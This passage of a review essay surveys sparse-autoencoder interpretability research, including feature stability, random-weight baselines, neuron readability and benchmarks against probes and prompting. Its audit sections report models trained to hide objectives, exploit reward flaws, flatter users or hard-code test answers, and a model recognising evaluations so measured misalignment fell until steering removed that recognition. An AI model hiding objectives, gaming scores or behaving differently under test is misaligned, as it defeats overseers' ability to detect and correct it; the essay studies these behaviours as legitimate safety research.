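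To compare the two dictionaries, the researchers paired each feature in one with a feature in the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They made one set of pairs from the encoder weights and another from the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both sets and a similarity of at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 46 degrees. A match this close is unlikely to be chance, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

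The SAEs shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Larger dictionaries and more active features lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs, which fits Delisle and Tan's later results.

There seems to be a core of features that most runs find and a large group that hardly ever recurs. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of reappearing in each other run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight others. The real figure was about 35%. This is evidence against a simple version of one possible explanation, that the model has far more units than the dictionary has room for, so each run finds a different sample.

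Some features in that second group are still interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on detection. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE was almost unrelated to it. On average, features that recurred in more runs were easier to interpret. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up the activations, not a universal list of the features the model uses.

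*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear under another seed. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. These results are more reassuring for experiments on features with strong effects than for searches for rare concepts. They also mean that two SAEs can perform alike while many of their features differ, a point that *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes in its subtitle.

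Gerasimov and colleagues also used synthetic data to show that unstable features can describe something real. Suppose a model stores the time of day as a position on a circle, which takes two dimensions. One SAE might cover the circle with directions at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, and another with directions at 2, 6 and 10. The closest pairs are 60 degrees apart, a similarity of 0.5, so none would count as shared. Yet both SAEs have found the same plane, which is part of the model. They differ only in their directions within it, which depend on each SAE's training run.

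### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to emotion, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI research has a similar problem. Several interpretability methods, including SAEs, produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

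Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In some copies, the random weights had the same average and spread as the trained ones. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote descriptions for 100 features from each SAE and tested the descriptions by fuzzing.

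For the largest model, the scores from the trained and random versions overlapped. They differed more in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier used such scores to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's usual starting numbers in a trained model with new random numbers every time the token appeared, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

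The control suggests why random models score so well. A random transformer still starts from the same numbers each time it processes a given word, and its later activations preserve some of that information. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that activates on "Tuesday" even though the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays, and a description of that feature will be accurate and score well.

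Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models that the interpretability scores did not capture. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature active on a single token has an entropy of zero, while one spread evenly over eight tokens has three bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if features there represent more abstract concepts. In random models it stayed low. The study is therefore strong evidence against using average interpretability scores as proof that a feature reflects learning, but only weak evidence that SAEs find the same things in trained and random models.

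### Random parts inside the SAE

Another approach is to keep the trained model and make part of the SAE random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after first testing SAEs on synthetic data with known features. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 true directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones.

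When every direction was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. BatchTopK, one of the three, found only three out of 3,200. The task was possible, since TopK found 99.9% of them, but a high reconstruction score did not show which designs had found the true directions.

The researchers then made some directions much more common than others, as in real text. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the others recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing most of the directions. The simulation also treated directions as independent of one another, unlike real concepts.

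Korznikov and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B for the test on real activations. In one baseline, they fixed every decoder direction at its random starting value and trained the rest of the SAE. In another, they fixed the encoder weights instead. In the mildest baseline, which they called soft-frozen, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

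The soft-frozen SAEs came close to fully trained ones. With the JumpReLU design, they explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained SAEs. With BatchTopK, their descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. They also did as well or better on a causal editing test, which changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that others, such as the language people speak there, stay the same.

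But "soft-frozen" directions are far from random, because the 0.8 limit leaves them plenty of room to learn. A direction at the limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any perpendicular direction that training favours. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

The fully frozen baselines are a fairer test, and they did worse. With random decoder directions, variance explained fell from 85% to 58%, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. The two kinds of SAE were indistinguishable only in the probing test, in which researchers choose the single feature that best separates labelled examples of a concept. Both scored 0.70 at one sparsity level. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance, much as some spots in the salmon's brain matched the photographs.

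Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs. This reading is right, since their results give little support to the stronger claim that trained features are no better than random ones.

### A theory of atomic features

In October 2026, Peng and colleagues replied to the sceptics with a theory that predicts which features should recur. They assume that a model builds each activation from a small number of "atoms", each with a fixed direction, and that the activation contains enough information to identify them. They prove that if the atoms occur in enough different combinations, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active features. A smaller dictionary could do this only with at least twice as many active features for some inputs.

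They explain this with an invented word. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk could save space with a single word for the pair. But to mention a tree on its own, they would need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been better. The argument depends on trees sometimes appearing alone, because no method can separate two atoms that always occur together.

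Real SAEs are too small to hold every atom and reproduce activations only approximately. The main result, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. It says that as a dictionary grows, it recovers more and more of the atoms, starting with the most common. An SAE with *m* features is sure to recover an atom if

atom's frequency ≥ C × (combined frequency of all atoms outside the *m* most common)

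where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. The SAE must also allow the right number of active features and come reasonably close to the lowest possible error.

The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the *r*th most common atom is proportional to 1/r², the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the *m*th is roughly proportional to 1/m, so the formula covers atoms with r up to about √(m/C). Even if C were only 1, a dictionary with 131,072 features would be guaranteed to recover only the 362 most common atoms. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations.

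If the theory is right, many features in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one, SAEs trained on two different text datasets should share the features that are common in both, and large enough SAEs should contain both general features and the specific ones that fall under them.

To test these, the researchers trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on two embedding models, one from Google and one based on Llama. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, which a search engine, for example, can compare with the lists for other texts. The training data contained 90 million texts.

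Peng and colleagues used the same 0.7 threshold as Paulo and Belrose and found that about 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. When they compared features by when they were active instead of by direction, the figures were 60% for one model and 66% for the other. Between SAEs of the same size trained on different text, 26% to 59% of directions matched. For principal component analysis, the standard way to summarise such data, the median was 1%.

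For the third prediction, they used labelled hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. On average, the two largest SAE sizes recovered every level best. The largest SAE for Google's model also had a feature for food, another for potatoes and another for hash browns and rösti.

### How the theory explains splitting

Peng and colleagues explain splitting by the number of features an SAE has available for a group of related atoms, such as "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one feature, it learns a mixture that is active on all pets. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and the general feature disappears. With three, it can learn each atom separately, so the general feature returns.

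The mixtures are called molecules. One feature in a 4,096-feature SAE was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest SAE had separate features for these three subjects.

The number of active features seems to matter at least as much as the size of the dictionary. In the experiment with words starting with "a", the SAE with 2,048 features could use 32 at a time and the largest could use 128. When the researchers let the smaller SAEs use 128 as well, the general feature no longer disappeared. Allowing more active features may therefore be a simple remedy for splitting, but Google DeepMind's frequency-weighted interpretability scores tend to fall as the number of active features grows.

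Even in this theory, some directions are not unique. If "dog" never occurs without "pet", then

p × pet + d × dog = (p + λd) × pet + d × (dog − λ × pet)

Here p and d are the strengths of the two atoms, and the words stand for their directions. For any λ of zero or more, both features are active on the same inputs as before, but the dog direction has changed. Researchers could therefore get different steering directions from two SAEs whose features are active on the same inputs.

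A λ of −1 would produce absorption, since the strength of "pet" would become p − d, which is zero when p and d are equal. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a specific atom can be stronger than its general one, which would make p − d negative. Whether language models satisfy this assumption is an open question, and much of the theory's case for optimism about large SAEs depends on it.

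### How far the reply goes

The disagreement with Paulo and Belrose is smaller than it looks, because the 70% figure comes from comparing a small dictionary with larger ones, which offer more possible matches. When Peng and colleagues compared equal-sized dictionaries, they got 26% to 59%, a range that includes Paulo and Belrose's figures of 30% and 42%. The models and matching rules differ, but both studies found substantial overlap between dictionaries, along with a substantial share of features that didn't recur.

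The theory helps explain the pattern, since it implies that common features should recur. Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features tend to be rare fits this prediction well. Paulo and Belrose's data fit it less well, because many unshared features were active fairly often, although the most frequently active features did recur in all nine SAEs. Peng and colleagues' main tests can't resolve the question because they varied size and training data, not the seed.

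The choice of embedding models is a more serious limitation. An embedding model's final output is a list of numbers, which no later layers process. Finding persistent features in that list therefore can't show that a language model uses the same features to predict the next token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

Features may also recur because of the text rather than the model. The largest SAEs for the two embedding models shared about 11,000 features, judged by when they were active, including features for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. Peng and colleagues suggest that different models may share the same atoms. But concepts that stand out in the text could produce the same agreement, just as single words produced good features in the random networks that Heap and colleagues studied. Repeating the tests on an embedding model with random weights would help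 separate these explanations.

### Back to neurons

A different objection, raised in late 2026, was that researchers might not need learned features at all. The model itself applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and researchers can find neurons without a second training run. If neurons were also readable, they would be the obvious units to study.

Neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B can have large negative activations as well as large positive ones, and each sign is called a "neuron pole". Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, estimated that about 90% of these poles do a single main job, often alongside a few minor ones that grew out of it. About 7% do two related jobs, and researchers can't yet explain the last 2% to 4%. Counting poles instead of whole neurons makes the neurons look slightly more specialised, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative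 counts as two single-job poles.

In what Cammarata calls preliminary audits, about 97% of neurons were something other than arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations, in small samples. He says that the estimate changes with the thresholds. One neuron activates strongly on the *Titanic* and more weakly on topics such as other voyages and steam engines, so a rater who counts the weaker activations will find a broader job. The estimate also depends on what counts as "one job". Another neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as natural growth from one idea to the next, but a rater who saw only the final neuron might list two unrelated jobs.

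*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical companion published in November, studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

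These results are impressive, though random text is an easy comparison, as it is for SAE features. In another test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The test gives better evidence than detection because it checks how strongly the neuron responds and whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from it.

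Both works rely mostly on strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues tested whether that is justified. On each token, they removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If tenfold more training compute lowers loss by 11%, as in the earlier SAE example, that rise is equivalent to training with a little over 40% less compute. Inserting an SAE into GPT-4 had a much larger effect, equivalent to 90% less compute, though that experiment replaced a different part of a different model.

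The 92.2% figure excludes an extra expert that processes every token, which the test left untouched, as inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. The post also reports tests on 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

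In the largest Gemma 3 model, that number comes to about 4,600 neurons per layer, while the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs have between 10 and 150 active features per token. The comparison is rough because the SAEs don't have to meet the same limit on loss. Still, even when individual neurons are readable, researchers can have a very large number of them to interpret.

It is also unclear how accurate the neuron descriptions are on unusual text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which documents Goodfire's results are based on, and suggested testing on nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

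### What a neuron adds

In work for the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream. They read this list using the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic describes as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron that is active on seemingly unrelated topics can be adding the same thing to both. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B added "John" in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in text about the Gospels, the fourth of which is by John.

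This figure counts cases rather than neurons, and it measures what a neuron adds in a given case, not everything that activates it, so it doesn't imply that 99% of neurons have one job. The "John" neuron would pass this test but might fail one based on its inputs. Cammarata's 90% and the Fellows' 1% therefore suggest the same conclusion, but neither figure confirms the other.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts. Shone and Dunlap report in a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

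### Superposition with readable neurons

These results weaken the original case for superposition, which relied heavily on neurons that nobody could interpret, but they don't refute it everywhere. As the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, superposition among a layer's neurons would give some of them several meanings, so finding that each neuron has only one would count against superposition in that layer. The current evidence doesn't show this, because it depends on setting aside weak activations, where small amounts of interference would appear.

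In the largest Gemma 3 model, each layer has about 21,500 neurons, which all write to a residual stream with about 5,400 dimensions. If most of those neurons add something distinct, their directions must overlap. Readable neurons would then be a reason to expect superposition in the residual stream, which is close to Linsefors's position.

A transcoder replaces an MLP, whose neurons can already be studied directly, so researchers who use one now need to show that its shorter lists justify the extra error and the dependence on a seed. An SAE on the residual stream has no such alternative, because the individual numbers in the stream have no special meaning. The features from Claude 3 Sonnet came from the residual stream, so the case for studying them doesn't depend on MLP neurons being hard to read.

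## Sparse autoencoders against prompts, probes and text search on the same tasks

An SAE's features could be useful even if they don't match the units a model uses. Researchers can test this by giving SAEs and simpler methods the same task and measuring success without reference to features, for example by how well each method spots dangerous requests. Few such comparisons existed before 2025. Several appeared that year, and SAEs did poorly in most of them.

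### Spotting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran one of these tests on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The classifier had to detect harmful user requests from the model's activations at layer 20. The team expected SAE features to have an advantage on unfamiliar data. A linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, including coincidental ones in its training set, whereas a classifier built from a few features for concepts like danger or violence should depend mostly on those concepts.

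The 4,046 training prompts came from public collections of harmful and harmless requests. The researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks. They also made some alarming text harmless by asking the model only to do a task such as counting the words in the text. Another 3,850 prompts came from different collections and used disguises absent from the training data.

The score was the AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the new collections. No single SAE feature could fit even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features fit them and also did well on held-out prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new collections, where the team had predicted it would do better.

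Part of the problem was the SAE's training data, since further training on chat conversations closed about half the gap. Another part was the reconstruction error. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, its score on the new prompts fell by 0.048, which means it went from misranking about one pair in a thousand to about one in twenty. With the chat-trained SAE, the score fell by 0.039. The loss was under 0.003 on familiar prompts, so testing only on familiar kinds of data would have missed it.

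Smith and colleagues could not settle on a full explanation. Harmful intent may not break down into a few simpler concepts, or it may, but the SAE missed some of them. The SAE's dictionary may also contain features for accidental patterns that separate the training prompts just as well.

### Scarce, noisy and shifted data

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (ICML 2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared SAE probes with five baseline methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE probe, they took the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to them. The baselines used the model's raw activations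 and included logistic regression and small neural networks.

To imitate someone choosing a tool, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data for each task and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Choosing the method before seeing the test scores avoided a mistake they had made early on. In a blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that SAEs seemed to win on some very noisy datasets when they compared the best test scores, but the advantage disappeared when they had to choose the method first.

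With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers then cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and, in a direct comparison with logistic regression, flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions, even though a short list of meaningful features ought to help there by leaving less room to learn noise.

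They also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature for mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 in English but 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French, because it was not active on the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, was active in every language shown. Features evidently differ a lot in how far they generalise, and a name like "mentions of living rooms" doesn't indicate how far a feature will.

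Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one biology task. That study used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only activations at the last token. When they applied Anthropic's approach to 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. When they added a baseline that could also use the whole prompt, the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent gain came from the uneven comparison.

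They also compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Researchers usually measure progress in SAE design by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but lowering that error had not clearly produced better probes.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites an exception, work by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs seemed to give better classifiers for personal information, though not on English-only data.

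### Whether a perfect SAE would have won

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to treating these results as a test of SAEs. Even if an SAE split every activation into readable features with nothing missing, he would not expect a classifier built from a few of those features to generalise much better than a linear probe. In his view, the experiments tested the hypothesis that classifiers are more reliable when they depend on only a few concepts, and the arguments for that hypothesis were weak to begin with.

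A reader of Kantamneni and Engels's post explained that if a concept is made up of fifty simpler ones, a probe limited to 16 features must leave most of them out, while a linear probe can use them all. Another possible explanation, from a commenter on the DeepMind post, is that the model's concept of harm differs slightly from that of the people who labelled the data. The linear probe would then learn the labellers' version and the SAE the model's version, which may better predict what the model will do.

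These are good objections to using the results as evidence about which features are real, but they barely strengthen the case for using SAEs as detectors. A company that wants to block harmful requests needs a detector that fits its own definition of harm, and it can train a linear probe to do this with a few thousand labelled examples and no dictionary. Neel Nanda, whose team ran the DeepMind test, replied to Marks that he would have been happy with an SAE that came close. He took a large gap to mean that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because the model lacks them or because the SAE is flawed.

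### Steering compared with a plain instruction

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its 500 concepts came from the published names of SAE features for these models, so each concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. A language model wrote 144 labelled examples per concept for the methods that need training.

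The simplest of those methods is the difference in means:

direction = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

The researchers used this direction for both detection and steering. The table also includes LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, and ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, which learns one direction for both tasks.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
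|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

In detection, the features' names seem to have caused most of the problem. When the researchers ignored the names and chose the feature that best separated the labelled examples, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. A classifier that only counted words, and never used the model's activations, did about as well. Counting words may have worked unusually well here, since it can exploit quirks of machine-written examples.

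The steering score is the harmonic mean of three ratings that Wang and colleagues later used, so an answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. If every usable answer scored 1.5 and the rest scored zero, prompting would have produced a usable answer about 60% of the time and SAE features about 11%. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for SAE features stayed near 0.165 on both.

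Prompting has an obvious advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions. The difference in means lacks that advantage and still beat the SAE features. The choice of simple method matters, though. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE features, so a direction that separates two groups of texts well isn't necessarily effective for steering the model.

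### Attempts to close the gap

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* reports that choosing features by their effect on the output closes most of the gap with the supervised methods in AxBench. We would expect such an improvement if poor feature names were holding SAEs back.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the features' automatic names with labels written by people. The labels were topic tags, such as "baseball", that users add to their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and found the tag this share best predicted. They kept only the strongest matches and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several of the sites, Gemma 2 9B steered with these features scored close to the LoRA result from AxBench, but below prompting.

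This comparison somewhat favors the SAE. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's own 500 concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen steered only toward concepts for which they had found a good feature. The tags were also simpler than the automatic names, and prompting scores rose with them too. Their more convincing result is that features with the new labels almost matched prompting when rated only on expressing the concept. This held up fairly well even without selecting features by their effect on the output. Good labels therefore identify features that cause what their names suggest. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and don't expect it to replace prompting in products.

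Other work studies which features to steer together and how strongly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best set to steer with, and suggests adding similar features that splitting has separated from them. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that the arrangement of a feature's neighbours in the dictionary partly predicts how strongly it must be steered, with rank correlations of up to about 0.55 in absolute value. On Qwen3-8B, the arrangement predicted only whether a feature would respond at all.

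SAEs are attractive mainly because they need no labels, and these improvements remove some of that advantage. Anyone with enough labelled examples to pick the right feature could also average the activations for each class and subtract one average from the other.

### The audit of a hidden objective

An audit is a fairer test of SAEs, because the auditors don't know which concept to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training scored answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

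The three successful teams' methods included SAEs, but all three also had the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. In such an audit, a team can use an SAE to find a suspicious feature and then look for training documents on which it is active. Semantic search does something similar without an SAE, using an embedding model to find the documents closest in meaning to a query, such as one about an AI that games its scoring.

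Marks later wrote that semantic search was a good baseline in this audit. Google DeepMind adds that a small part of the training data was obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". If a text search can find the same documents, finding them with an SAE is not evidence that the SAE's features offer anything special. This removes one of the best-known examples of SAEs succeeding at a realistic task.

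Marks thinks the result mostly shows that people can understand training data without interpretability tools more easily than he had realised, and that this counts against the whole field of interpretability, not just SAEs. However, semantic search requires the training data, which outside auditors rarely have, while an SAE requires only the model's activations.

Researchers have since automated this audit. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. The agent had chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools, so these figures don't show how much the SAE contributed either.

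### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the tools separately in *AuditBench*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model and had one extra tool in each condition. It investigated every model 16 times per tool and finished each run with ten guesses, of which only one had to be right.

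With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all prompt-level techniques in which another language model wrote a varied set of inputs:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Having the model continue plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer for it | 51.6% |

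When the agent had to think of the inputs itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The SAE tool ran 50 general prompts through the model, listed the 50 most active features at each token, and filtered out tokens where the features had no common theme. It helped little on any type of model.

Sheshadri and colleagues single out one case where SAEs helped, in which the model was quietly sceptical of AI regulation. The agent detected the scepticism in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE, which listed features for AI governance and criticism of government. But two of the prompt-level tools succeeded in 15 runs each, and another tool that reads activations succeeded in 14.

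Another case suggests that the agent was partly at fault. One model wrote the expected answers to test cases into its programs when it couldn't solve a problem. The SAE tool returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the agent then asked only general questions about puzzles and code. These models are also artificial, and narrow fine-tuning can leave traces that a model with a naturally acquired flaw would not have.

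Related tests had similar results. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested ways to uncover secrets that models had been trained to keep. An auditor given information from inside the model did better when it came as tokens than as descriptions of SAE features. Writing the start of the model's answer was also highly effective. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Looking inside a model can still help in an audit, since agents using natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, beat the baselines in tests reported on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread.

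### Test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

SAEs seem well suited to suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested, because the concept is abstract and prompts can suppress it only roughly. Anthropic's researchers ran their existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, and the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising the tests. When Anthropic's interpretability team subtracted a direction for test recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%, according to Google DeepMind.

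According to Hua, who was working on a similar project, Anthropic found that SAE features related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, became more active during the model's later training. Anthropic steered the model with these features and with directions from pairs of contrasting prompts. One prompt in a pair might present a scenario as real and the other as fictional, and subtracting one prompt's activation from the other's gives the direction. This is the difference in means with a single example on each side. Steering reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, and sometimes made misaligned answers more common.

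Google DeepMind reported that a direction from a single pair of prompts worked best. Nanda's team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and would have expected them to make it easier to steer against an abstract concept like this one. Nanda opened a talk about the team's approach, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with this case. He concludes that researchers should try the simplest methods first and develop complicated ones only when those have failed.

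This is reasonable advice, but the SAE features gave evidence that something related to testing had grown stronger during training, which a steering direction alone would not have revealed. The pair of prompts worked better once the researchers knew what they wanted to suppress.

Subtracting a direction for test recognition could have caused the bad behaviour behind the 8% figure instead of uncovering it, because the direction might contain something related to misalignment. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened, but treats it as an important possibility to check. In Claude Opus 4.5, the next model Hua discusses, both kinds of direction again reduced mentions of testing but had little effect on misalignment.

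### Concepts nobody listed

Most of these tests begin with a concept that someone has already named, and *Position* argues that this explains the poor results. Detection and steering methods take a known concept as input, and labelled examples of it are usually easy to get. Discovery means finding an unknown concept, such as what in a set of medical records predicts an outcome, or what unnoticed property of a text biases a model's answers. A linear probe can't help with discovery because it needs labelled examples.

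In the DeepMind test, Smith and colleagues looked at the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts and found one that seemed to respond to question marks. All the harmful prompts were instructions, so only the harmless set contained questions. They weren't sure they would have noticed this problem with linear probes alone. They fixed it and several other formatting differences before running the final comparison, and the linear probe beat the SAE on the cleaned data.

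Kantamneni and colleagues checked whether simpler methods could find flaws like these. In one of their datasets, the task is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. A feature that was mostly active on punctuation scored 0.82, which led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that its highest values were also on punctuation marks.

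Their other example is CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One feature seemed to detect bad grammar, and when it differed from the labels, it often appeared to be right. The researchers had three large language models classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority answer differed from the label for about 25% of them. Logistic regression also helped identify mislabelled sentences, but the feature was considerably more accurate on them. This makes sense, because logistic regression learns from the faulty labels, while the SAE learned its feature without them.

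The simpler methods could therefore find the same flaws, but by then the researchers knew from the SAE what to look for. Kantamneni and Engels say in their post that the SAE made the work considerably easier, partly because a public website already had descriptions of the features. They also doubt that their probe method would catch a flaw if it were the second or third most important pattern in the data, since a probe gives one direction, while an SAE gives a list of features. They suggest a benchmark in which people have to do many such investigations in a short time.

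Tulu 3's habit of writing "I hope it is correct" is a stronger case for SAEs, because the alternative method, a search by a language model, failed. But SAEs added little in AuditBench, which also tests discovery. This may be because a person had time to study the features in the Tulu 3 case, while in AuditBench an agent had to pick out the useful ones during a short investigation.

Marks defends another use of sparse autoencoders, removing a known concept when no available data isolates it. In one experiment, a classifier that predicted people's occupations from short biographies had learned to rely on gender. Researchers could identify the gender features by reading their descriptions and switch them off, without labelled data on gender. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. Marks accepts that this made the task easier than it had seemed, but thinks there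 will be harder cases that no word list could solve. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common, because researchers could usually create the missing data with similar effort.

| Task | Model and data | SAE result | Result with simpler methods |
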